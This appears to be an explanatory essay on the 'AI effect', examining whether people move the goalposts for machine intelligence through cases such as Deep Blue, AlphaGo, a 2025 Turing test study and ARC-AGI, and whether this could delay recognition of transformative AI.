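# How shifting definitions of intelligence affect recognising transformative AI in real time

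## What is the claim about definitions and recognising transformative AI?

The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have complained about it since the 1970s, mostly because it denied them credit. Their successes came to be seen as ordinary programming, and only the unsolved problems were still called AI. The effect also raises a more serious worry about recognising transformative AI, which some people expect to bring a change as large as the industrial revolution, and possibly a much faster one. If each advance looks like mere computation once a machine has made it, governments, firms and the public may still be waiting for "real" intelligence when the change is well under way.

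*Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, a November 2025 article in Scientific American, illustrates the worry with a conversation. Its writer, Deni Ellis Béchard, asked a friend when AI would achieve humanlike intelligence, and the friend answered that it already had. The friend thought most people in 1995 would have called the systems of 2025 humanlike or even superhuman. Béchard partly agrees. He writes that software that can converse about science and draft a serviceable will would have alarmed people in the 1990s, yet it barely made the news when a language model passed the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell machine from person by text alone.

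This is a guess about reactions nobody recorded. People in 1995 might also have been wrong, since they had never used a fluent machine and had no practice finding its weaknesses. The anecdote makes it plausible that standards have changed, but it doesn't show whether changing them was a mistake.

The recognition lag is the time between a change and its acceptance by the people who would have to act on it. The claim is that the AI effect would lengthen this lag for a transition caused by AI.

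### Where the idea comes from

The complaint has no single author. O'Toole (2024), in *Quote*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, dated fifteen versions of it between 1971 and 2017, ten of them from 1982 to 1988. In the oldest, which Donald Michie credited to Bertram Raphael, the term AI covers problems "we do not yet know how to solve properly by computer". A widely quoted version, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore", is usually attributed to John McCarthy, one of the field's founders. The earliest such attribution O'Toole found dates from October 2011, after McCarthy's death.

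The versions differ on whether a program is disqualified by being useful, being understood or simply succeeding. "If it's useful, it isn't AI" dates from May 1982, "If you can understand how it works, it isn't AI" from September 1982, and "Anything computers can't yet do is AI" from February 1984. Of the three criteria, only understanding looks like a possible reason to reconsider whether a program is intelligent, because only it involves learning something about how the program gets its results.

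Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, described the pattern at more length in 1979, writing that each time somebody got a computer to do something, such as play good checkers, "there was a chorus of critics to say, but that's not thinking". Her phrase "odd paradox", which appears in the 2004 edition of her book *Machines Who Think*, describes a slightly different pattern, in which practical successes soon disappeared into whatever field had a use for them and left AI researchers to deal only with the failures.

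The most quoted version of the idea comes from the computer scientist Larry Tesler, but most people misquote it. Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) gives it as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet" and calls it Tesler's theorem. Tesler writes in his online *CV* that what he actually said, in about 1970, was "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". The date relies on his memory, and the earliest example of the corrected wording in O'Toole's list is from 2017. Tesler's explanation is that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that anything a machine or an animal can do must be something other than intelligence.

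The remark by Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, is one of the versions about understanding. He told *Wired* in March 2002 that whenever researchers figure out a piece of AI, "it stops being magical; we say, 'Oh, that's just a computation.'" Two months later, Prospect's *There's more to AI than meets the eye* (2002) repeated the first half of the sentence and called this habit "the AI effect". The words "boring old computing", which follow the quotation, are the columnist's. The column's main example is handwriting recognition. Once it worked well enough to sell, people decided that it had never been AI.

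All of this is testimony, much of it from people in the field who felt they got too little credit, and some of it is jokes. It shows that insiders noticed a pattern, but not how often the pattern occurred. It also conflates a subject leaving AI with people deciding that the ability takes no intelligence, though the first can happen without the second. For example, programs that factor polynomials, integrate and differentiate were an early goal of AI research, and O'Toole notes that once they worked well, the subject moved to the study of algorithms. The worry about a missed transition depends on the corrected version of Tesler's remark, which, like McCorduck's chorus of critics, is about intelligence itself. The misquoted version is about the name of a field. O'Toole adds that the old attitude may be obsolete.

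### AGI, transformative AI and the intelligence explosion

What exactly would people be late in recognising? Three terms compete here, and they pick out different events.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, loosely, AI with roughly human breadth of ability. OpenAI's Charter describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while the company's web page *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A machine that answered every question better than any expert, but acted only when told to, would meet the web page's definition but not the Charter's, which requires autonomy. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) dates the Charter to 2018 and reports that a new set of principles from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gives AGI less weight.

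Other organisations use different definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and the human authors checked, compares eight definitions, including one of transformative AI. One requires only that machines carry out most professions as well as a typical human, another that they match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task, and a third scores systems by percentage against a model of human cognition. The choice of definition changes forecasts a great deal. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for "high-level machine intelligence" was 2047 and for "full automation of labor" 2116. Sarma and colleagues also report that in wargames held in 2024, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning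 they thought they had.

The term "transformative AI" was deliberately defined by effects on the world, to avoid the question of intelligence. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) roughly defines it as AI that sets off a transition at least as momentous as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He was writing for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker that had to decide which causes matter most, so he wanted a category based on how many people a development affects and how deeply. Under his definition, it doesn't matter whether the system is conscious or has emotions, and the system may lack many human abilities as long as it has enough of them to change the world on that scale.

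Because this leaves much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition, which a system can meet in any of three ways:

- It can do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that "ultimately becomes widely credited" with driving such a transition.
- It can do the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide, or more than half of total wages, at a cost similar to that of employing people.
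- It is itself the main driver of the transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

The clause about jobs names a year, so that criterion for recognising transformative AI stays fixed even if the jobs themselves change, but the clause about science depends on what people eventually give credit to. If they credited the new technology and forgot the AI that developed it, the test as written would exclude an event it was meant to include.

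An intelligence explosion is self-reinforcing progress in which AI systems speed up the making of better AI systems. The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, and History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* reproduces the passage from his 1965 paper. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good assumed superiority in every intellectual activity, but his argument requires it only in designing machines. A system that was excellent at designing AI and mediocre at everything else could start the same loop, if design were the only thing limiting progress.

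The following cases show how far the three terms come apart.

| Hypothetical system | AGI, by OpenAI's Charter | Transformative AI, by Karnofsky's rough definition | Intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds up technology as much as the industrial revolution did, but can do few other jobs | No | Yes | Only if AI is among the technologies it speeds up |
| Outperforms people at most paid work without supervision, but its developer never releases it | Yes | Not yet | Possible, if the developer sets it to AI research |
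| Designs ever better AI systems and does nothing else well | No | Not by itself | Yes |
| Lets a handful of analysts watch a whole population | No | Depends on what follows | No |

Karnofsky's own two definitions can give different results for the unreleased system. It does not meet the rough definition because it has changed nothing yet, but it meets the clause about jobs if it is cheap enough to run, because that clause concerns only what a system is capable of. Karnofsky says that neither definition strictly implies the other. Sarma and colleagues handle such cases by distinguishing when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it begins to have measurable effects on society. On their account, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour before 2045 may both be right. Someone could likewise recognise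 the capability promptly but the transformation years late, or the reverse.

### The argument in five premises

A criterion, in what follows, is a test or condition that someone says a machine must meet to count as intelligent, general or transformative. The worry then comes to this:

1. People change their criteria for machine intelligence when machines meet them.
2. Nothing they have learned about the test or the machine warrants the change.
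3. Those who would have to react to a transition judge by whether the system counts as intelligent.
4. No other signal reaches them sooner.
5. The transition is fast compared with the time they need to correct the error.

Therefore they recognise the transition late.

"Late" here means later than they would have recognised it with unchanged criteria, and too late for some of the things they would have wanted to do. The argument needs all five premises to be true. Someone who gave each an 80 per cent chance, and thought them independent, would give all five together about a 33 per cent chance. The premises are probably not independent, so this only illustrates how quickly the probability falls as likely premises are combined. Even if a premise is false, recognition may still not come in time, for reasons unrelated to anyone's definition of intelligence, such as a developer keeping a system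 secret or official statistics arriving slowly.

Premise 1 requires the same person, or at least the same institution, to ask for something, get it and then ask for more. It fails if criteria have stayed the same, or if different people held different criteria all along. For example, a critic who asked for good chess in 1970 and another who asked for common sense in 2000 disagreed with each other, but neither changed their criteria. A shift also matters for the conclusion only if it occurs among people whose judgement guides those who have to react.

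A change of criterion can also be correct. If a program passes an examination because the answers were in its training data, anyone who finds this out should stop treating the examination as evidence of wider ability. This revision is warranted because it rests on something learned about the test or the machine, not merely on the machine's success. If all the revisions were warranted, premise 2 would be false and the AI effect would not be an error. The lag might still occur, because a person can be right that a system is unintelligent but wrong to infer that it will change little. Transformative AI, on Karnofsky's definition, does not have to be intelligent. The error would then be using intelligence as a guide to impact, as premise 3 describes.

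Whether the people who matter have this habit depends more on institutions than on words. The label has consequences in the contract between Microsoft and OpenAI. Under the October 2025 version, Scientific American reports, Microsoft keeps special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI, a declaration that a panel of experts must verify. By contrast, the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as Sarma and colleagues describe them, call for stricter precautions when a system shows a specific dangerous capability, whether or not anyone would call it generally intelligent. Companies have also adopted AI without settling on a label. In 2002, according to Prospect, nine of the ten largest American credit-card companies used neural networks to look for fraud, and they evidently did not need to think of the software as intelligent to buy it.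 If most of those who must react are like the card companies, shifting definitions may confuse many discussions without delaying any decisions.

Premise 4 fails if another sign reaches the people concerned before a revised view of the machine's intelligence would, and they accept that sign as a reason to act. Sarma and colleagues propose several signs defined without the word intelligence, such as AI systems completing multi-week software projects on their own or automating more than half of AI research. Wages and productivity are other candidates.

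The remaining question is how fast the transition would be. Failing to recognise it for three years would matter little if it took sixty, because most of the change would still be to come, but a two-year transition would already be over. Karnofsky's definition specifies how large the change must be but not how fast, and the historical transitions he uses as his measure were slow compared with a government's term in office. An intelligence explosion is the obvious way for premise 5 to come true, though Good's reasoning does not by itself determine how long each round of improvement would take. If the rounds took decades, people could keep revising their idea of intelligence and still have time to notice what the machines were doing.

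## Have the criteria for machine intelligence changed once machines met them?

Premise 1 is a historical claim, so testing it means comparing what named people said before and after a machine met their criterion. The usual examples are chess, Go, the Turing test and the ARC-AGI puzzles. They include one clear reversal, over chess, and much disagreement between people who never changed their minds.

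### Chess

Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the book that made Tesler's remark famous, also offers ten speculations about the future of AI, which Hofstadter warned were personal opinions that might change as AI developed. In one, he expected that any chess program able to beat everyone would be a general intelligence with moods of its own, which might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry. Ernest Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, quotes the passage and remembers finding it far-fetched even in 1979. Hofstadter's speculation implies that a program that beats the world chess champion must be a general intelligence, or very nearly one.

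IBM's Deep Blue lost 4–2 to the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996 and beat him in May 1997. It listed the legal moves in a position, then the possible replies, and so on for several moves. A formula scored the position at the end of each line by adding up the values of the pieces (1 for a pawn, 5 for a rook, 9 for a queen) and adjusting for such things as the safety of the king. The program worked backwards from these scores, assuming that both players would choose their best moves. It skipped lines that could not affect the result. Korf (1997), in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, put its speed at about 200 million positions per second.

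Deep Blue could not have discussed poetry with anyone. Writing between its two matches, Davis noted that it could not even answer whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. He thought Hofstadter's prediction had been disproved, but he agreed with the underlying point that a reasoner that can step outside the game and think about it is far more capable than one that can't. Davis added that a later program's victory would not change this, so he had no need to revise his view in 1997.

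Hofstadter had treated chess in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* as a creative pursuit on a level with music and literature, but he later revised that view. *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a New York Times report on the 1996 match carried by The Spokesman-Review, quotes him as saying, "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He said Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but a chess player could bypass deep thinking, much as an aircraft flies without flapping its wings. He now ranked chess below music and literature because it lacked their emotional depth, and said he would find it terrible if a computer produced either at an artistic level.

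This is the kind of reversal that premise 1 describes. It is somewhat ironic, since Scientific American credits Hofstadter himself with a version of the AI effect. The timing is odd, though, because Kasparov had just won the match, so no machine had yet met the condition. Hofstadter said that the gains of the previous decade had persuaded him, so he was reacting to a trend. Perhaps he was honestly revising his view on good evidence, or perhaps he was changing the criterion before a machine could meet it. It is a separate question whether he was right to think less of chess rather than more of the machine.

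His later remarks are only weak evidence that he raised his standard for machine intelligence again. In a 2013 profile, excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he answered Deep Blue's success with "so what?", because it revealed nothing about how people play chess. This standard may well be older than his view about chess, since the profile also describes him as distancing himself from AI research almost as soon as he joined it, because he wanted to understand the mind.

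Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research and a Nobel laureate in economics, drew a different conclusion from the same match. In 1957 he had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. He told the Times that he had been wrong about both the date and the method, since he had expected selective search, which examines only promising moves, to matter more than brute force. Like Hofstadter, he had expected champion chess to need something resembling human thought. But Simon said, "I would call what Deep Blue does thinking," whereas Hofstadter concluded that chess needs no thought.

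The philosopher John Searle told the same reporter that Deep Blue was no more important than a pocket calculator, and that human intelligence requires consciousness. He had already published a book against the possibility of mechanical thought, so he had no earlier claim to retract. Kasparov was more generous at the time. In Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, he wrote that he got his first glimpse of artificial intelligence when Deep Blue offered him a pawn in the first game.

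John McCarthy is a more awkward case. People attribute to him the complaint that nobody calls a program AI once it works, yet he was among Deep Blue's best-known critics. McCarthy (1997), in *AI as Sport*, a book review for Science, compared computer chess to a genetics that had spent its time breeding racing fruit flies: "We would have some science, but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies." He thought the programmers had substituted computing power for thought, and he named three habits of human players that they had given up or never developed:

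- People consider only the promising moves. Programmers dropped this around 1969 because early programs sometimes threw out good moves.
- People recognise that a move is bad because a similar one was bad in a parallel position. An early Soviet program could do this, but the programs of 1997 spent most of their time rejecting the same moves millions of times.
- People divide the board into regions and analyse them somewhat separately. On a board 32 squares wide, he argued, humans would play almost as well as before, while existing programs could no longer search deeply.

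He wanted tournaments to limit computation severely, so that programmers would have to find better ideas.

McCarthy was criticising computer chess before Deep Blue won. In a draft written eight years earlier, he complained that chess programming had taken on "the characteristics of a sport and of a business", and that Deep Thought, an earlier machine, needed millions of times as much computation as a grandmaster to beat one (McCarthy, 1989). He did not deny that Deep Blue belonged to AI, but he objected that researchers had learned too little from building such machines.

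He may also have overstated how blindly the machine searched. In a footnote to his review, he concedes that Deep Blue did discard some moves deep in its search. In IEEE Spectrum's *How Computer Chess Changed Programming*, one of the machine's builders mentions "a lot of selective elements", though he says the team won by engineering, without digging into the essence of human intelligence. Simon's description, a mixture of brute force and selectivity, seems more accurate than either pure calculation or humanlike thought.

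IBM said on its website that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence. Korf objected that searching ahead with a scoring formula was among the oldest techniques in AI, and noted that IBM seemed to equate AI with imitating human thought. He also suspected a commercial motive, because years of broken promises had given the term a bad name and IBM was using the matches for marketing. IBM did give some credit to "expert systems", a more respectable term, because Deep Blue used a table of opening moves. By Korf's account, IBM made the denial for both matches, so the 1997 victory did not cause it.

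Some apparent reversals involve two different people. The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue* reports that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had dismissed formidable chess computers as science fiction, and that Selmer Bringsjord, after Deep Blue's win, called creativity the true test of a machine. Bringsjord isn't bound by Dreyfus's mistake, so these claims don't show one sceptic retreating from chess to fiction writing.

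### Go

Even before Deep Blue won a match, Paul Saffo of the Institute for the Future, a think tank, asked what "the new arbitrary measure" would be. According to The Spokesman-Review, he suggested a computer that played Go, or one that could fill in a tax form without being audited.

A year later, The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) gave Go a much larger role, describing a computer's victory over a human champion as a future sign that AI was "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing". This was partly because Go has so many possible moves. A chess player has about 35 legal moves on an average turn and a Go player about 200. Looking four moves ahead gives roughly 1.5 million possibilities in chess and 1.6 billion in Go, and the gap grows with every further move. Go positions are also harder to score, because there is no king to protect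 and a single stone can turn a winning structure into a lost one. David Fotland, who wrote one of the best Go programs, said that brute force was worthless and that a program would have to "play smart like a person". Piet Hut, an astrophysicist who liked the game, thought it might be a hundred years before a computer won.

The wait ended in less than nineteen years, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. Discover's *Go Go AlphaGo* reported that experts had thought such a win unlikely even by 2030. The program combined two neural networks, which had learned to judge moves and positions, with a search that repeatedly played out the rest of the game in simulation. So Fotland was right that exhaustive search would not succeed. It is harder to say whether AlphaGo played "like a person", and he had given no test for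 that.

The journalist who wrote the 1997 article is the best candidate for someone who then withdrew the standard. In The New York Times' *To Beat Go Champion, Google's Program Needed a Human Army* (2016), he recalled explaining "why humans would long remain the champions". The new headline shifts some of the credit to the people behind the program, though nothing in the 1997 article had required a machine to win without them. But an editor may have written the headline, and a writer can admire AlphaGo's engineers without taking back what he once said about AI, so this is at most a possible reversal. Hut's forecast of a hundred years was wrong, but it was about timing and was not a criterion he could later change.

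Some people accepted the result. The subtitle of Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* called it "a decisive step on the road to overtaking the natural variety" of intelligence. The Times had said in 1997 that a win would show roughly the same thing.

The Go challenge predates Deep Blue's victory at chess. By the summer of 1997, Chen Zhixing, a retired chemist, had already spent six years on his Go program, and a foundation in Taipei was offering $1.4 million for a program that could beat a champion. After Deep Blue, people put more weight on the game. According to Slate's *Be Like Lee* (2016), many had argued that Go was different from chess and "a more human game". We can't check whether those people changed their own criterion, because we would need to know what they had said about chess before 1997, and a phrase like "many argued" doesn't identify them.

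### The Turing test

Alan Turing proposed his imitation game in 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, each trying to convince the interrogator that it is the human. The machine passes if the interrogator can't reliably pick out the person. Turing argued that if people could not tell the two apart, they would have no grounds for calling one intelligent and not the other. He thought the test could cover almost any field of human activity because it relied on conversation.

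Jones and Bergen ran this three-way version in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). In the two-way version, a judge talks to one partner and decides whether it is human. The three-way version is harder for the machine because the judge can compare it directly with a real person. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a website for hiring research participants. Participants played eight rounds, sometimes as judges and sometimes as human witnesses. A judge had five minutes to question both witnesses on a split screen before saying which was human. The final analysis covered 1,023 games.

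The machines were two recent language models, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B, and two baselines, GPT-4o and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Some versions received only basic instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others were also told to play a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. The following figures are win rates, the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human.

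| System | Students | Prolific workers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A rate near 50 per cent could mean that the machine is convincing or that the judges are guessing. ELIZA's low score is evidence against guessing, and guessing can't explain GPT-4.5's 73 per cent, since interrogators chose the model significantly more often than the real person. GPT-4.5 passed the test as usually understood, but it did not pass reliably without the persona, because the students could tell it from their fellow students.

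As the previous section mentioned, a machine passing the Turing test barely made the news. This muted reception is only weak evidence for premise 1, because many people had rejected the test long before any machine passed it. Jones and Bergen trace the complaint that human judges are too easily fooled back to 1964, and they mention a count of more than 800 claims and counterclaims about the test. Anyone who had always thought the test too easy could consistently ignore the result. Better evidence would be someone who accepted the test before 2025 and rejected it afterwards.

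The test conditions are also open to dispute. Turing suggested five minutes but left open who the judges should be and whether they should have a stake in getting it right. Jones and Bergen used lay judges and suggest that experts, longer conversations or rewards for accuracy might give a different result. Anyone who now insists on expert judges and an hour of questioning isn't contradicting Turing, but the demand would be more convincing from someone who had already made it in 2020.

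The transcripts suggest a different kind of change, in what judges test for. Only 12 per cent of games included questions about knowledge and reasoning, the sort Turing had imagined, while 61 per cent included small talk about daily life. One of the judges' most accurate reasons for deciding a witness was human was that the witness didn't know something "that any AI should know". The successful persona prompt told the model that it did not have expansive knowledge of the world and should not pretend to. Ignorance that would have given a machine away in 1950 helped one pass in 2025. Jones and Bergen suggest that because computers have become so good at logic and calculation, people may now regard social intelligence as the hardest thing for machines to imitate. That would be the AI effect across a whole population, though nobody has comparable transcripts from the 1950s, and judges trying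 to spot a machine aren't necessarily expressing a view about intelligence.

### ARC-AGI

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first ARC puzzles in 2019 together with a definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. By this definition, a system is more intelligent if it masters unfamiliar tasks faster and with less data. Being good at many tasks would not prove it intelligent, because it may simply have trained on all of them.

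The puzzles are meant to measure this. A solver sees a few pairs of small coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the rules use only ideas that small children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry. Chollet reported that average people scored about 85 per cent.

In June 2024, in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Chollet whether AI would be on track for AGI if a model scored 80 per cent on the test within a year. "Quite possibly, yes," Chollet replied, provided the model had not trained on material designed to anticipate the test. By AGI he meant the ability to master any problem quickly from very little data. He also said he would change his mind about language models more generally if he saw a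 critical mass of cases in which a model adapted on the fly to something truly new.

Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that an early version of OpenAI's o3 model had scored 75.7 per cent within the competition's cost limit, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computation. GPT-3 had scored 0 per cent in 2020, and GPT-4o 5 per cent in 2024. Chollet, who co-runs the prize, called o3 a genuine breakthrough that could adapt to tasks it had never seen. He also wrote that it was not yet AGI, because it still failed some very easy tasks. He added that the test had never been "an acid test for AGI", and that the organisation had said so dozens of times that year.

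These two positions are compatible if the question in June was whether AI would be "on track", but the wording is uncertain. The published transcript has "Are we then on track for AGI?", while a machine transcript of a clip from the interview has only "then AGI", and Patel titled the clip *If an LLM solves this then we'll probably have AGI* (2024). If Chollet was answering the shorter question, he came much closer in June to offering 80 per cent as a sign of AGI itself. Either way, he seems to have come to think less of the test. In January 2025 he wrote on Bluesky that passing the first version showed that a system had more than zero ability to handle unfamiliar problems, but showed little about how close it was to human intelligence.

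He had some justification for this. OpenAI had trained o3 on three quarters of the public practice puzzles, and ARC Prize had not yet tested a version without that training, so it was unclear whether the system met his condition. He also argued that o3 differed from ordinary language models because it searched through possible solutions. This distinction let him praise o3 while keeping his doubts about language models, though he acknowledged that he could only speculate about how o3 worked.

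ARC-AGI-2 was not designed in response to o3, so the organisation's replacement of the test looks less suspicious than it might. It had been in development since 2022, when language models scored close to zero on the first version, and work on a third version in a new format had also begun by the time of the o3 result. ARC Prize predicted that o3 might score under 30 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, while a smart person would score over 95. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a far lower figure. However, OpenAI changed o3 before releasing it in April 2025, so the 3 per cent and the 87.5 per cent on the first version may not come from the same system. The 3 per cent also does not show how well later models can do on ARC-AGI-2.

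ARC Prize did make a smaller change after o3's result, requiring efficiency to be reported because the score depended so heavily on spending. The cheaper run cost about $26 per puzzle and the expensive one about $4,560, compared with roughly $5 for a person. The rules already included a cost limit, and efficiency had been part of Chollet's definition of intelligence since 2019. But his definition concerned how much experience a system needs to learn from, not how much computing it uses to answer.

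Chollet also proposed a general criterion in December 2024, that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This criterion requires new tests over time, and introducing them doesn't move the goalposts because the standard stays the same. However, nobody can ever be certain that it has been met, because someone may always think of another task.

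Chollet's interview with Patel contains a more troubling case for anyone trying to recognise transformative AI. Patel asked him to imagine that AI had replaced every remote worker and was generating trillions of dollars, and asked whether that could still be mere memorisation. "Sure," said Chollet, provided the work didn't change, adding that automation is not the same as intelligence. He expected there to be more software engineers in five years, not fewer, because their work constantly presents new problems, but he allowed that memorisation could automate many jobs. Someone who held his definition and never changed it could watch that whole transition and correctly report that the machines were not intelligent.

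### How often did the same person change?

| Case | Before | After | Did the same person or body change a stated criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofstadter, chess | Only a general intelligence will beat everyone (1979) | Chess doesn't require thought (1996) | Yes, a year before Deep Blue won a match |
| Simon, chess | Expected a champion program to rely on selective search | Deep Blue thinks | No |
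| Searle, chess | Machines can't think | Deep Blue is like a calculator | No |
| McCarthy, chess | Too much computation, too little science (1989) | The same (1997) | No |
| IBM, chess | Deep Blue doesn't use AI (1996) | The same (1997) | No |
| New York Times journalist, Go | A win would be a sign that AI is nearing "the real thing" (1997) | The winner needed a "human army" (2016) | Unclear |
| Turing test | Turing accepts it (1950), and critics reject it from 1964 on | A pass attracts little notice (2025) | No, these are different people |
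| Chollet, ARC-AGI | 80 per cent would "quite possibly" put AI on track for AGI (June 2024) | A pass says little about closeness to human intelligence (January 2025) | Partly |

Only Hofstadter's case is a clear reversal. Chollet's is a partial one, and the journalist's is a possible one. One in eight is not an estimate of how common such reversals are, because writers usually pick cases that seem to fit, and three of the people in the table come from a single newspaper report. A list chosen this way should exaggerate how often people change their criteria, yet most of the people on it did not change theirs, which counts against premise 1. However, the list would miss anyone who dropped a criterion without telling a reporter. A real measurement would require asking a large group of people to write down their criteria, then asking them again after machines had met those criteria.

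The cases better support a weaker version of the premise. Public attention moved from chess to Go and then to other tests, though few individuals can be shown to have changed their own criteria. It moved because, at each stage, the people whose criteria were still unmet had the most to say. An official who took the standard from whichever critic was speaking at the time would see it rise after every success, even if no critic had changed theirs.

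## Why might people discount an ability once a machine has it?

Few of the people in the cases above changed a criterion they had stated, but people who work on AI have reported the habit for decades and give two reasons for it. Brooks's remark about magic turning into computation suggests that an ability stops looking intelligent once somebody can explain how the machine does it. Tesler thought people were protecting their idea of what makes humans special. Which reason applies matters for premise 2, that the change is unwarranted, because someone defending human uniqueness may have learned nothing about the machine except that it succeeded.

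The two reasons also lead to different predictions about large language models. If people discount an ability because researchers can explain how the machine does it, they should discount language models less than they discounted Deep Blue, because researchers can only partly explain how a language model arrives at a particular answer. If people are protecting human uniqueness, they should discount language models more, because conversation is closer than chess to what they value in themselves.

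### Does explanation dispel the impression of intelligence?

In "Intelligence as an emotional concept", the last section of his 1948 report "Intelligent Machinery", Turing wrote that whether we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict its behaviour, or if there seems to be little plan behind it, we have "little temptation to imagine intelligence". On this view, two people could watch the same machine and only the one who hadn't worked out its rules would call it intelligent.

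Turing went on to describe "a little experiment" in which a judge plays chess against a person and against a "paper machine", a second person who chooses moves by following written rules. He had tried something like this himself, and reported that the judge may find it quite difficult to tell the opponents apart. This suggests that a player who only follows rules can pass for a thinking one if the judge doesn't know the rules. The experiment does not test the claim about explanation, which would require the judge to read the rules and then say whether the paper machine still seemed intelligent.

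Interpretations differ on whether Turing thought the observer's contribution was a mistake. The word "temptation" suggests he did. But the test he built on this idea depends entirely on the impression a machine makes, and in a 1952 radio discussion he wanted judges who were not experts on machines, which would exclude the people best able to explain away its answers. So he may have meant that seeming intelligent to ordinary people, under suitable conditions, is part of being intelligent, much as looking red under normal light is part of being red. If so, the case for calling fluent machines intelligent would weaken if the public grew bored with them, even if the machines had not changed.

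Turing's condition also requires people to both explain and predict a machine's behaviour. People who call a language model "just statistics" can usually outline how its developers trained it, but they can't predict how it will answer a new question. They may well be discounting it for a reason other than Turing's.

The best modern evidence on explanation comes from consumer research. Tully, Longoni and Appel, in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), report seven studies of how people's knowledge of AI relates to their willingness to use it. They mostly measured knowledge with multiple-choice tests of 17 or 25 questions rather than self-ratings. People who knew less about AI were generally more willing to use it. Most people expect the reverse, and all 36 executives surveyed at a European insurance company would have aimed AI products at customers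 who knew more.

The first of the seven studies compared 27 countries. When one country had twice the AI expertise of another, its agreement with favourable statements about AI products was on average about 6 percentage points lower, or under 4 points lower after adjusting for life expectancy, education and income. The other six tested individuals.

| Study | Participants | Measure of willingness | Change per extra correct answer |
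|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 234 American undergraduates | Would use a chatbot for written assignments (5-point scale) | −0.05 |
| 3 | 401 online workers | Use of AI tools in the past six months (5-point) | −0.09 |
| 4 | 1,006 people, representative of the US | Prefer AI to a human for five tasks (7-point) | −0.10 |
| 5 | 1,000 online participants | Welcome AI products in general (7-point) | −0.04 |
| 6 | 1,099 online workers | Prefer AI to a human for 26 tasks (7-point) | −0.05 |
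| 7, tasks that seem to need human traits | 1,006 members of a consumer panel, split between the two versions | Prefer AI to a human for ten tasks (7-point) | −0.12 |
| 7, tasks that do not | As above | As above | +0.08 |

These effects are modest. Based on the reported statistics, knowledge accounts for about 10 per cent of the variation in willingness in Study 4 and about half a per cent in Study 5.

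Tully and colleagues think the reason is that AI seems magical to people who know little about it. Someone who knows little may assume that a program has a sense of humour if it can predict which jokes people will find funny, while someone who knows more sees that matching patterns could be enough. In Studies 4 and 5, participants rated how far they agreed with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". For each question about AI that participants answered correctly, their agreement was 0.09 points lower in Study 4 and 0.13 points lower in Study 5. Feelings of awe, which only Study 5 measured, were 0.14 points lower per correct answer.

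So far this fits Brooks and Turing. But participants in Study 5 also rated how capable AI was at seven tasks, including composing a song, writing a news article and piloting a plane, and those who knew more about AI rated it as more capable. On average, someone who got five more answers right on the test found AI about 0.65 points less magical and about 0.35 points more capable. In a follow-up to Study 6 covering all 26 of its tasks, people who knew less again did not think AI more capable. Perceived capability therefore can't explain why they were more willing to use it. In Study 5, the link between knowing less and being willing to use AI grew stronger once the analysis accounted for capability and fear.

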